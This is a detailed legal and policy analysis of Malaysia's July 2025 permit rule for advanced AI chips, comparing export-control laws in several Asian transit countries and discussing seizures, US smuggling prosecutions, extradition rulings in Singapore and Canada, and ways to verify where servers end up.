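In June 2025 the Malaysian trade ministry, MITI, was looking into press reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to train language models. On 17 June it said that such servers were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act, according to MLex's *Malaysia to probe use of Nvidia, AI chips for LLM training* (2025). On 14 July MITI announced in a press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), that the export, transshipment and transit of these chips required a permit, with immediate effect.

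The Strategic Trade Controller, a ministry official, issued a directive under section 12 of Malaysia's 2010 Act, the catch-all for unlisted goods, without Parliament passing a new law. Section 12 requires anyone who has reason to believe that an unlisted item may be used for a "restricted activity" to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it. The offence is failing to give this notice. Once notified, officials decide whether the export may go ahead and can require a permit.

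MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) applies this procedure to AI chips and to computers containing them. It uses the US thresholds, so it covers single H100s and B300 servers, which the older entry for fast computers does not cover.

According to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved for unintentional breaches. The rules also apply in free trade zones.

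### What triggers the duty

The Directive keeps the Act's narrow definition of restricted activity, which concerns weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. An exporter has to notify MITI only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for such an activity.

Suppose a trader in Kuala Lumpur sells twenty B300 servers to a video app company in Shenzhen. According to MITI's press statement, the trader needs a permit. Under the Directive, however, the trader need not notify anyone unless something about the buyer suggests a link to weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Rahmat Lim interprets the Directive this way in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), but adds that MITI might in practice expect notice of every shipment. In *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*,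 Baker McKenzie is also unsure how closely MITI will look at sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

MITI's guideline for industry goes further than the Directive. Under its steps, exporters submit an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical specification or they cannot tell whether it does. The steps do not list suspicion as a condition. An exporter would be sensible to follow them, but a guideline cannot create a crime, so a defendant could rely on the wording of the Act.

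Prosecutors could reasonably argue that MITI has already informed all exporters. Section 12 also applies to anyone whom the authorities have "informed" that an item may be used for a restricted activity, and the Directive opens by notifying all exporters of controls on chips "that may be used in a restricted activity". However, the Directive later specifies when the duty arises, and being informed by the authorities is not among the grounds it lists.

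The other reply is that the Act's definition also covers dealing with people who do such work. If a Chinese cloud company sells computing power to a nuclear weapons laboratory, then selling servers to that company might count as a restricted activity, whatever those servers are used for. Prosecutors would still have to show that the trader had reason to suspect the connection.

Malaysia could settle the argument by adding the chips to its list of strategic items. Section 9 would then require a permit for every export, transhipment or transit of the chips, whatever the buyer planned to do with them. In July 2025, MITI described the Directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed that step. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2025), MITI had earlier proposed letting itself update the list without publishing an order in the official gazette, and hoped to make this change by January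 2026. In November 2026, ministers still cited the July 2025 requirements as the control on AI chips.

Section 8 of the Act also lets the minister name prohibited end users, to whom nobody may export even unlisted goods. Malaysia could use this power, which resembles the US Entity List, to stop chip sales to a particular Chinese company whatever the chips' technical specifications.

### The words "US origin"

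MITI's press statement refers to chips "of US origin", but the Directive does not, and Rahmat Lim and Baker McKenzie both note that it covers chips from any country. It would also apply to Huawei's more powerful Ascend processors. The broader wording helps prosecutors, because a judge might not accept that an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and built into a Taiwanese server is American.

The permit application takes US export controls into account. An applicant must attach a re-export licence from the "originating countries" and the manufacturer's export classification. The checklist on MITI's form makes clear that the licence meant is "The US Re-export License (if applicable)", although "originating countries", taken literally, would require a Taiwanese licence for most Nvidia chips.

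The annex also classes some computers as *unlisted* items even though Malaysia's strategic items list already specifies them in entry 4A003. The Act defines unlisted items as those that are not on that list, so the same server cannot be both. MITI seems to have adapted the category from the American regulations, changing the suffix ".z" to ".u".

An eight-chip H100 server probably exceeds the performance threshold in entry 4A003, and Baker McKenzie notes that anything on the strategic items list needs a permit whether or not the Directive covers it. Prosecutors could then charge the exporter under section 9 without having to prove any suspicion about weapons. The defence would no doubt cite MITI's June 2025 statement that Nvidia servers were not controlled goods.

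### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The servers, which officers valued at RM52.9 million, had been declared as "computer components", and officers believed they were bound for another Asian country. Customs seized them and opened an investigation under section 12, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026).

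Officers found 30 more servers in the same zone on 15 October, worth about RM49.5 million and this time declared as electronic components. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked them to the network behind the June shipment. She said the authorities had tied at least five cases to that network, with seizures totalling more than RM100 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

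52.9 + 49.5 = RM102.4 million

The two known seizures therefore account for nearly all of that total, unless customs rounded it down a long way, so the other cases were probably much smaller. The June servers averaged about RM735,000 each (roughly US$180,000) and the October ones RM1.65 million (roughly US$400,000). An eight-chip H100 server costs about US$300,000, so the June servers may have been older models or held fewer chips. Customs has not named the models, and in October it declined to say where the chips were made, according to The Standard's *Malaysia foils $12 mn AI chip smuggling bid*.

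In both cases customs called in a Malaysian company that had helped with the shipment. AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* reported no arrests as of 28 October, and no charges were publicly known by early December.

A section 12 charge against a freight company would be hard to prove on the published facts. The false labels suggest that someone expected trouble if customs officers knew what was in the boxes, but they do not show that anyone suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction. A false customs declaration is much easier to prove, and under Malaysia's Customs Act it carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to RM500,000, or both. Malaysian prosecutors may therefore bring charges over the false statements instead, as prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan did.

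The cases may also end without a trial. The Strategic Trade Act provides for forfeiting seized goods when nobody is prosecuted, and MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) describes regulations that let officials settle certain offences out of court. Forfeiting the June shipment would cost its owner more than twice the maximum fine for a company.

Section 4 applies the Act to people of any nationality anywhere in the world, and "export" includes causing goods to be taken out of Malaysia. A broker in Singapore who orders the onward flight could therefore face Malaysian charges. The Act's extraterritorial reach is narrower than that of US export controls, because the goods have to leave from Malaysian territory.

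### What the permits miss

The permit rule applies when chips leave Malaysia. As of November 2026, Malaysia did not require a licence to import them or require data centres to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry told the newspaper that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity served the Chinese market. A Malaysian company can rent its servers to a customer in Beijing, or sell them to that customer's Malaysian subsidiary, without a Malaysian permit.

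On 12 November, reporters asked Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about a local firm, linked to the Singapore company Megaspeed, that was accused of channelling chips to Chinese users. If such firms buy GPUs for their own data centres, he replied, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

Customs officers also have no import record to compare with the servers still in the building. Johari said the same day that some tenants had rented space in data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). But he later told journalists at a summit in Shenzhen that he had not yet seen documents proving it. "We cannot simply accuse," he said (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions,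 probes alleged re-exports*). On 19 November his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would run its own review under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

### The disclosure plan

Johari has proposed a law that would require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by then, and 55 of them were running. Johari later said the disclosure requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The government expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

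The count of imported chips is the useful part, because inspectors could compare it with what they find on site. Electricity figures will help much less. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 B300 servers that draw about 14 kilowatts each, and the operator quietly sends 50 of them to China:

1,000 × 14 kW = 14 MW

50 × 14 kW = 0.7 MW

The maximum load falls by 5%, but a working data centre's load varies by far more than that depending on what its customers are doing. Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. Serial numbers and site inspections would be a better check, but Johari has not said whether the law will include them.

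Many data centres rent out only space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that these operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them.

On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS may not have a full list, because most shipments to Malaysia before 19 November 2026 needed no US licence. Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors hold the records. US law also keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

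Malaysia could collect the names itself by requiring importers to register these chips with customs. The ministry wrote its export directive in four weeks, so it could probably introduce this requirement well before parliament passes a data centre law.

### The same shipment in other countries

Whether a server can lawfully go on to China depends heavily on which country it stops in. The table shows where it is an offence to send an eight-chip server, with either H100s or B300s, to an ordinary commercial buyer in China without a local permit. It covers only servers that have entered the transit country and that the exporter describes truthfully.

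| Country | Main law | H100 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Directive of July 2025 | Probably | Disputed |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, with a list extended in May 2025 | Probably | Possibly |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act, with a catch-all amended in 2020 | Probably | Only with a weapons link |
| India | Foreign Trade Act 1992 and the SCOMET list, aligned with Wassenaar in 2017 | Probably | Only with a weapons link |
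| United Arab Emirates | Non-proliferation decree-law of 2021 | Probably | Only with a weapons link |
| Thailand | Act on weapons-related trade, 2019 | Doubtful | Only with a weapons link |
| Indonesia | No general strategic trade law | Probably not | Probably not |

Whether H100s need a permit in these countries mostly depends on the same international control-list entry for fast computers and on whether the chips' speeds should be added together, which is disputed. These answers are based on the laws named, and ministries can quickly change the lists under those laws.

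None of these laws depends on whether a product is American in origin. Japan, for example, controls the export of listed items regardless of where they were made. New entries that took effect on 28 May 2025 include integrated circuits with high memory bandwidth. Hamamoto, who writes on export controls for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, explains that the text names no destinations, so an exporter needs a licence for any country. AI processors depend on very fast memory, so the B300 may well fall under the new entry, depending on the entry's exact technical definition. Japan overhauled its catch-all controls in October 2025, according to TIMEWELL. An unlicensed export can bring up to seven years in prison, or ten if it concerns weapons of mass destruction.

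India's export control list is called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and copies its entries, including the one for computers. India does not apply other countries' unilateral sanctions. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had shipped 1,111 Dell servers, of a model built for AI chips, to Russia for about $300 million. Whether those sales were lawful in India depended on SCOMET and India's own catch-all controls, not on American sanctions on Russia.

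South Korea's catch-all control is wider than Malaysia's because it has expressly covered conventional weapons since 2020, but it still would not cover a sale to a Chinese internet company. The Emirati law covers re-export and transit as well as ordinary exports, but its purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Thai law has the same purpose and gives a trader with a purely commercial customer a good defence.

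Indonesia is the easiest transit country for a trader. It regulates specific hazards, such as nuclear material and chemicals, but has no statute that controls dual-use goods in general. Most of the servers in Taiwan's Keelung case allegedly reached China through Indonesia, though the smugglers may have chosen that route because they had better contacts there.

### Where the rules come from

Malaysia adopted its permit rule a week after reports that Washington was considering limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). Donald Trump had also just threatened a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), describes the rule as a response to US pressure. MITI came close to admitting this when it told companies to comply with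 applicable international obligations to avoid "secondary sanctions" on their businesses.

Malaysia gives a different reason at the World Trade Organization, where members must report export restrictions. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records a July 2026 notification that justifies the permits under the security exceptions and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which is about weapons of mass destruction. This justification is consistent with the 2010 Act. A defendant could also quote it if prosecutors tried to use the rule against an ordinary commercial sale.

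Trade agreements are a more formal way to get such rules adopted. Malaysia signed its agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025, three months after introducing the permit rule, so the agreement did not cause the rule. But the agreement's commitment to cooperation on export controls would make the rule harder to repeal. The agreement's status is uncertain. It was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures, and Malaysia has had less reason to complete its own quickly since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Malaysia had made concessions to reduce.

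Indonesia and Thailand accepted similar language on export controls in joint statements with Washington in July and October 2025. The United Arab Emirates promised in May 2025 to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion, as part of a deal on AI data centres. These promises alone do not make traders criminally liable. Each government still has to change its own law or control list, and Indonesia has no general export control law.

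The US State Department launched Pax Silica, an even looser grouping, in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is a political statement and creates no offences. Although Singapore signed it, the country still does not enforce other countries' export controls.

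### Whose policy the rule carries out

The main objection to a rule like Malaysia's, and one China can fairly raise, is that it adopts another country's foreign policy. The rule uses US thresholds and requires applicants to have a US licence where one applies, so a refusal by BIS can lead to a refusal by MITI. When the US government changes its policy on a chip, as it did with the H200 in January 2026, the outcome of a Malaysian application may change too, without any policy decision in Malaysia.

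The usual reply is that the decisions remain national, since Malaysian customs officers choose what to inspect, prosecutors choose whether to charge, and a judge would decide what "restricted activity" means. That reply works well for the thresholds, because MITI wrote the figures into its own annex and they do not change when BIS revises its rules. Japan and India also borrow technical definitions from lists negotiated abroad.

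It works less well for the re-export licence, which gives a foreign agency something close to a veto. MITI could reduce the problem by treating the American decision as one piece of evidence about the buyer. But a company that exported with Malaysian permission and no American licence would still break US law, so few exporters would benefit.

Malaysian ministers have tried to separate export controls from investment policy. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that "We will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Six days later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion, but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies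 from investing in Malaysia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This position is workable for goods but will be harder to hold for data centres, where a Chinese company that Anwar wants as an investor may also be a customer that Washington wants to exclude.

The permit rule also did not exempt Malaysia from US licensing. In November 2026 BIS put Malaysia on the same list as Indonesia, which has no comparable rule. BIS considers a country's own export controls when it reviews each application, so the rule may still help individual buyers. If it doesn't, other transit countries will have little reason to copy it.

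## Extradition and evidence across borders

A permit rule like Malaysia's can also help the United States put a trader on trial in an American court. Countries normally extradite people, or hand them over to another country for trial, only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. This rule, called dual or double criminality, appears in virtually every modern extradition treaty, according to Currie's *When and Where Is a Crime a Crime* (2024). EU countries have relaxed it among themselves for certain crimes, but that does not help the United States in Singapore or Malaysia.

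A US indictment has no legal force in Singapore. The US government has to send an extradition request, a judge in Singapore decides whether it meets the legal conditions, and a minister then decides whether to hand the person over. The judge decides whether the evidence would justify a trial, not whether the person is guilty.

Dual criminality protects people from foreign claims of jurisdiction that their own country considers excessive. In *Wong Yuh Lan v Public Prosecutor and other matters* (2012), the Singapore High Court quoted a British judge, Lord Millett, who said that a country should allow others "the jurisdiction which we claim ourselves but no more". Few countries claim jurisdiction as broad as the US does for its chip rules.

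### Matching the offence or the conduct

Judges compare foreign and local crimes in two ways. Under the "ingredients test", they check whether the legal definition of the foreign offence matches that of a local one. Under the "conduct test", they ask whether what the person allegedly did would have been a crime in their own country.

Suppose that in late 2025 the director of the trading company in Kuala Lumpur flies a server with eight H100s to Shenzhen without a US licence or a Malaysian permit, and the US asks Malaysia for extradition. US prosecutors would have to prove that the server was subject to the EAR and that the director wilfully sent it to China without a US licence. The Malaysian offence instead requires that the server was on Malaysia's own list and that the director had no Malaysian permit.

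Under the strictest ingredients test, which Britain's House of Lords once adopted by three votes to two, the request would fail even if the server is on Malaysia's list. US prosecutors do not have to prove that it is, so the Malaysian offence has an ingredient that the US charge lacks.

Under the conduct test, the director exported a controlled server without a permit, which is a crime in Malaysia if the entry for fast computers covers the server. For a B300 server, the result would depend on whether the July 2025 directive applies to ordinary commercial sales, which is disputed.

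The conduct test also requires the judge to imagine the events as if the local country were making the request. If the judge only asks whether the director's export was a crime in Malaysia, the H100 request succeeds. But the US claim rests on the use of American technology in a Taiwanese factory, so a strict judge might instead imagine someone abroad sending a server made with Malaysian technology from a third country to China. Malaysia does not punish that, because its Act applies only when goods leave or pass through Malaysia. No court is known to have decided how to handle the foreign direct product rule in an extradition case.

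### Antennas and radio modules in Singapore

In late 2010 the US asked Singapore to extradite four people over two smuggling schemes. They were in Singapore at the time of the alleged crimes and had never been to the US.

Wong Yuh Lan was a secretary at a Singapore electronics firm owned by an Iranian, Hossein Larijani, and Lim Yong Nam was a sales manager at another firm. Between August 2007 and February 2008, a Minnesota company sent 6,000 radio modules to Singapore, believing they would be used there. The modules went on to Iran in violation of US sanctions. Coalition forces later found some in the remote detonators of unexploded bombs in Iraq.

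The other two, Lim Kow Seng and Benson Hia, ran a company called Corezing on the side and traded under false names. They wanted 55 antennas that US law classed as defence articles. After the manufacturer asked who would use them, an American middleman bought the antennas instead, changing the specifications so that the manufacturer would not recognise the order. The antennas cost US$81,950, but the paperwork for one shipment gave its value as US$40. They went to Singapore and Hong Kong without a US licence.

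The US had filed twelve counts, but Singapore's prosecutors pursued only one against each person, the American offence of conspiracy to defraud the United States. A district judge approved all four extraditions in February 2012. On 7 August, High Court judge Choo Han Teck upheld two of the extraditions and freed the other two people.

Choo rejected the argument that people who had never been to the US could not be "fugitives" from it, because it was enough that the US had power to try them. Choo also preferred the conduct test, partly because the ingredients test forces local judges to rule on foreign law, and because crimes in two countries seldom match exactly.

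The antenna charge passed that test because Singapore also punishes people who conspire to export military goods without a licence. The defence argued that the two men had acted entirely outside the US, and that Singapore law at the time did not cover people who plotted from abroad. Choo replied that sending an email counts as an act in the place where the recipient gets it, so a trader who emails an accomplice in the US has acted there.

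The offence also had to appear on a list in the extradition treaty, which Britain signed in 1931 and Singapore inherited. The list did not mention export controls, but Choo placed the case under "obtaining … goods, by false pretences" because the scheme had deceived US customs into letting the antennas leave the country.

The radio modules were different because Singapore banned only certain goods from going to Iran, and nobody had argued that the modules were among them. Prosecutors pointed to the false statements about the modules' destination, but Choo treated these only as steps towards breaking US sanctions. Choo added that Singapore's own government would have let the modules go to Iran as readily as to Thailand, so a similar lie to it would have made no difference. Extraditing the pair would have meant "the enforcement of another country's trade policies which differed from ours".

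Hia and Lim Kow Seng tried to challenge the ruling, but the Singapore Court of Appeal dismissed their motions in November 2012 because the law gave them no right of appeal, as it explained in *Hia Soo Gan Benson v Public Prosecutor and other matters* (2013). The US Department of Justice's *Two Extradited From Singapore in Connection With Plot* (2012) announced their arrival that December. They pleaded guilty to the only charge on which Singapore had extradited them, and the department's *Two Singapore Men Sentenced In Connection With Plot* reports their sentences.

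| Person | Goods | Singapore ruling, 2012 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim Kow Seng | Antennas | Extradition upheld | Pleaded guilty in June 2013, 37 months in prison |
| Benson Hia | Antennas | Extradition upheld | Pleaded guilty in June 2013, 34 months in prison |
| Lim Yong Nam | Radio modules | Freed | Extradited from Indonesia in 2016, 40 months in prison |
| Wong Yuh Lan | Radio modules | Freed | No later trial known |

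### The same man in Indonesia

Lim Yong Nam's victory protected him only in Singapore. Indonesia detained him in October 2014 at the US's request and extradited him in April 2016, according to IELR Blog (2017). Indonesia and the US have no extradition treaty, but Indonesian law lets the government extradite people without one when it judges this to be in the national interest.

In December 2016 Lim pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the US, the charge that Singapore had refused to act on. The US Department of Justice's *Singapore Man Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* says he admitted that he and others had lied to the Minnesota firm about the destination. He received a longer sentence than either man Singapore had handed over.

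A chip trader in the same position would have to avoid travelling to or changing planes in any country that might decide differently, because American prosecutors can keep an indictment open for years. US officials thanked Singapore for "substantial assistance" in the investigation, so a country may refuse to extradite someone and still help build the case.

### Meng Wanzhou in Canada

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 while she was changing planes. The US wanted to try her for fraud, alleging that at a meeting in Hong Kong in August 2013 she had misled the bank HSBC about Skycom, a company that did business in Iran. According to *International extradition*, by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, she was accused of describing Skycom as Huawei's partner when it was a subsidiary. HSBC could therefore have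 handled payments that broke US sanctions, and risked fines.

Canada had repealed most of its sanctions on Iran by the time of the case, so a Canadian bank would have risked no penalty for the same business. Meng argued that the US had presented a sanctions case as fraud. A similar argument had freed Lim Yong Nam and Wong Yuh Lan.

Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected Meng's argument in May 2020. Lawfare, a law and security publication, explains that fraud in Canada requires dishonest conduct that causes a "deprivation", which can be a risk of loss rather than an actual loss. The alleged lie to HSBC was the dishonest conduct, and the danger of US penalties was the risk. A later ruling in the case, quoted under *United States v. Meng* (2020), describes US sanctions law as part of the "factual matrix" of the alleged fraud. On this view, a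 Canadian judge can recognise that a foreign law puts a bank at risk without enforcing that law.

Holmes thought Meng's approach would define fraud too narrowly in extradition cases. She also answered the argument that Canada would be helping to enforce a policy it rejected. WorldECR's *Meng loses first hurdle of extradition case on ‘double-criminality’ argument* quotes her as saying that sanctions were not "fundamentally contrary to Canadian values in the way that slavery laws would be".

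The ruling did not send Meng to the US, because Holmes still had to consider the evidence and other objections. Before Holmes decided, Meng made a deal with US prosecutors in September 2021 and went home to China, and the prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei itself on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations, according to Frank's *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (2026). The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) notes that the trial had no human defendants. Huawei plans to appeal.

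### What the two rulings mean for chips

Both judges looked at conduct, which in each case involved lies, but they differed over how much American law to take into account. Holmes treated US sanctions as a fact that made the lie dangerous to HSBC. Choo left the sanctions out and asked what Singapore's own officials would have done.

Suppose a Singapore trader tells Dell that a data centre in Johor will use some B300 servers, then has them sent to Shenzhen. On Holmes's reasoning, the trader committed fraud, because the lie exposed Dell to a risk of loss in the form of a BIS penalty. On Choo's reasoning, a US extradition request would fail if the charge were a breach of US export controls, because Singapore's control list does not cover the B300.

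US prosecutors could improve their chances of extraditing the trader from Singapore by alleging fraud against Dell instead of export control violations, because Singapore's newer fraud offence would match that charge. But a lie told only to Dell's staff in Asia might fall outside US fraud law, which requires a core part of the fraud to take place in the US.

An eight-chip H100 server is more like the antennas, because it is probably on Singapore's list of controlled goods. But the treaty's list of offences may still prevent extradition. Choo relied on the deception of US customs to bring the antenna case within that list, and a trader who exported the server openly would have deceived no one. That trader could go to prison in Singapore for exporting without a permit and still not be extraditable.

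### Who stands trial

US prosecutors have so far mostly avoided these problems by charging people they could arrest in the United States. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today. The published report gives no names, but the departments probably meant six publicly announced cases, which have 17 defendants in total if a Texas company is counted.

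| Case | Defendants | Main charges | Known pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | Breaking the Export Control Reform Act | Not known |
| Florida, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Conspiracy to break the Act, smuggling, money laundering | Not known |
| Texas, December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global, Benlin Yuan, Fanyue Gong | Smuggling (Hsu and Hao Global), conspiracy to break the Act (Yuan), conspiracy to smuggle (Gong) | Hsu and Hao Global guilty |
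| Super Micro, March 2026 | Wally Liaw, Willy Sun, Steven Chang | Conspiracy to break the Act, to smuggle and to defraud the US | Sun guilty, Liaw not guilty |
| Thai server order, 2026 | Zheng, Kelly and English | Conspiracy to send controlled servers to China | Not known |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | Greg Lui | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Not known |

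In the largest case, prosecutors accuse three people linked to Super Micro of plotting to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that Liaw, a US citizen who co-founded the company, and Sun, a Taiwanese contractor, appeared in court in San Jose the day they were arrested. Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, was still a fugitive in October. The US has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

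Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial has moved to March 2027, after his lawyer told the court that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

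Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, was in California when agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, prosecutors say he and unnamed partners sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. They allegedly shipped the servers first to Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a US licence at the time, and gave US manufacturers false papers about the final destination. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers.

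The Florida defendants also lived in the US, though two are Chinese nationals (MLex, *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme*, 2025). They allegedly sent 400 Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia and received $3.89 million from China. US officers stopped two more shipments (Courthouse News). The group accused over the Thai order allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips (The Daily Signal).

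None of the 17 is known to have reached an American court by extradition. The tally therefore reflects where US agents can make arrests more than where diversion takes place. A broker in Los Angeles is much more likely to be arrested than a partner in Kuala Lumpur who did the same things, even though US law treats them alike. Many of these schemes also began with servers sold or shipped from the US, so the people arrested may come mostly from schemes of that kind. Schemes that send servers straight from a Taiwanese factory to Southeast Asia may never involve anyone in California.

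### Asking another country for evidence

Prosecutors who have a suspect in custody still need to prove what happened to the servers, and much of the evidence is abroad. They can formally request it through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. The other country's courts can then order a bank to hand over records or order police to search a warehouse. US prosecutors send their requests through a Justice Department office, and answers often take many months.

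The legal basis for sharing evidence with the US differs between the transit countries. Malaysia has had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the US since 2009, and Taiwan has a similar agreement, signed in 2002 by the two sides' unofficial representative offices. Singapore's only such agreement with the US covers drug trafficking, but its law lets it help any country that promises to do the same in return. Countries often require dual criminality for evidence requests too, especially when they have to use force or a court order. A Singapore judge may therefore be unable to order a freight company to produce its records if the only suspected crime is a breach of the EAR. If the US request also describes a lie to a supplier, the judge can treat that as a crime under Singapore law.

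Police forces and customs services also share information informally, which is faster than making formal requests. This information can help investigators decide where to look, but a prosecutor usually needs a witness or certified documents to use it at trial.

American prosecutors can get a lot of evidence without help from a foreign government. If a trader in Penang uses an American email service, a US judge can order the company to hand over the messages, even if it stores them abroad. Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro have to answer US subpoenas about their customers. Payments in dollars normally leave records at banks in New York. These sources seldom show the last part of the journey, when someone takes the servers out of a warehouse in Malaysia and loads them onto another plane.

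Slow answers from abroad do limited damage because prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, and a judge can suspend that limit for up to three years while they wait for the evidence. For a server diverted in March 2024, they could have until March 2032.

### Inspecting the servers abroad

BIS can also do a post-shipment verification, sending someone to check whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be. Export control officers at several US embassies make these visits, but in early 2025 BIS had only one such officer for all of Southeast Asia. The host country's government must consent to a check, and usually the company must too.

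BIS can put pressure on both foreign companies and their governments. If it cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it can place the company on its Unverified List, and suppliers then face extra conditions. A foreign government can block checks, but if it does so for 60 days, BIS may add the companies concerned to that list under a policy from October 2022. After another 60 days, BIS may move them to the Entity List.

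An inspection shows only what the officer sees that day. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun helped stage "dummy" servers for an inspection in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer about servers that had already gone to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes workers using hair dryers to remove serial numbers from the real servers and put them on empty shells. Counting boxes and reading labels proves very little, but an officer could have caught the swap by asking the staff to switch the servers on and comparing the numbers stored in the chips with the sales records.

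On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore and the US were discussing "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" and more information sharing. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that he called this complex because Singapore does not have full information about where the chips end up. Wong added that the US had not supplied everything requested for Singapore's own investigation.

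Neither government had published the details by early December. Singapore is unlikely to allow everything the word "enforcement" suggests, since letting foreign agents search or arrest people there would be unusual. A workable version would let US officers visit data centres accompanied by Singaporean police, as BIS agents did at Megaspeed in June 2025. Such visits would help most with servers meant to stay in Singapore and would do little about the much larger number that only appear on Singapore invoices.

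### Asking the chip where it is

Engineers have proposed a way to check a chip's location without a visit, called location verification. The chip holds a secret digital key that its maker installed at the factory. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the trusted computer measures how long the reply took.

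No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away:

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 km

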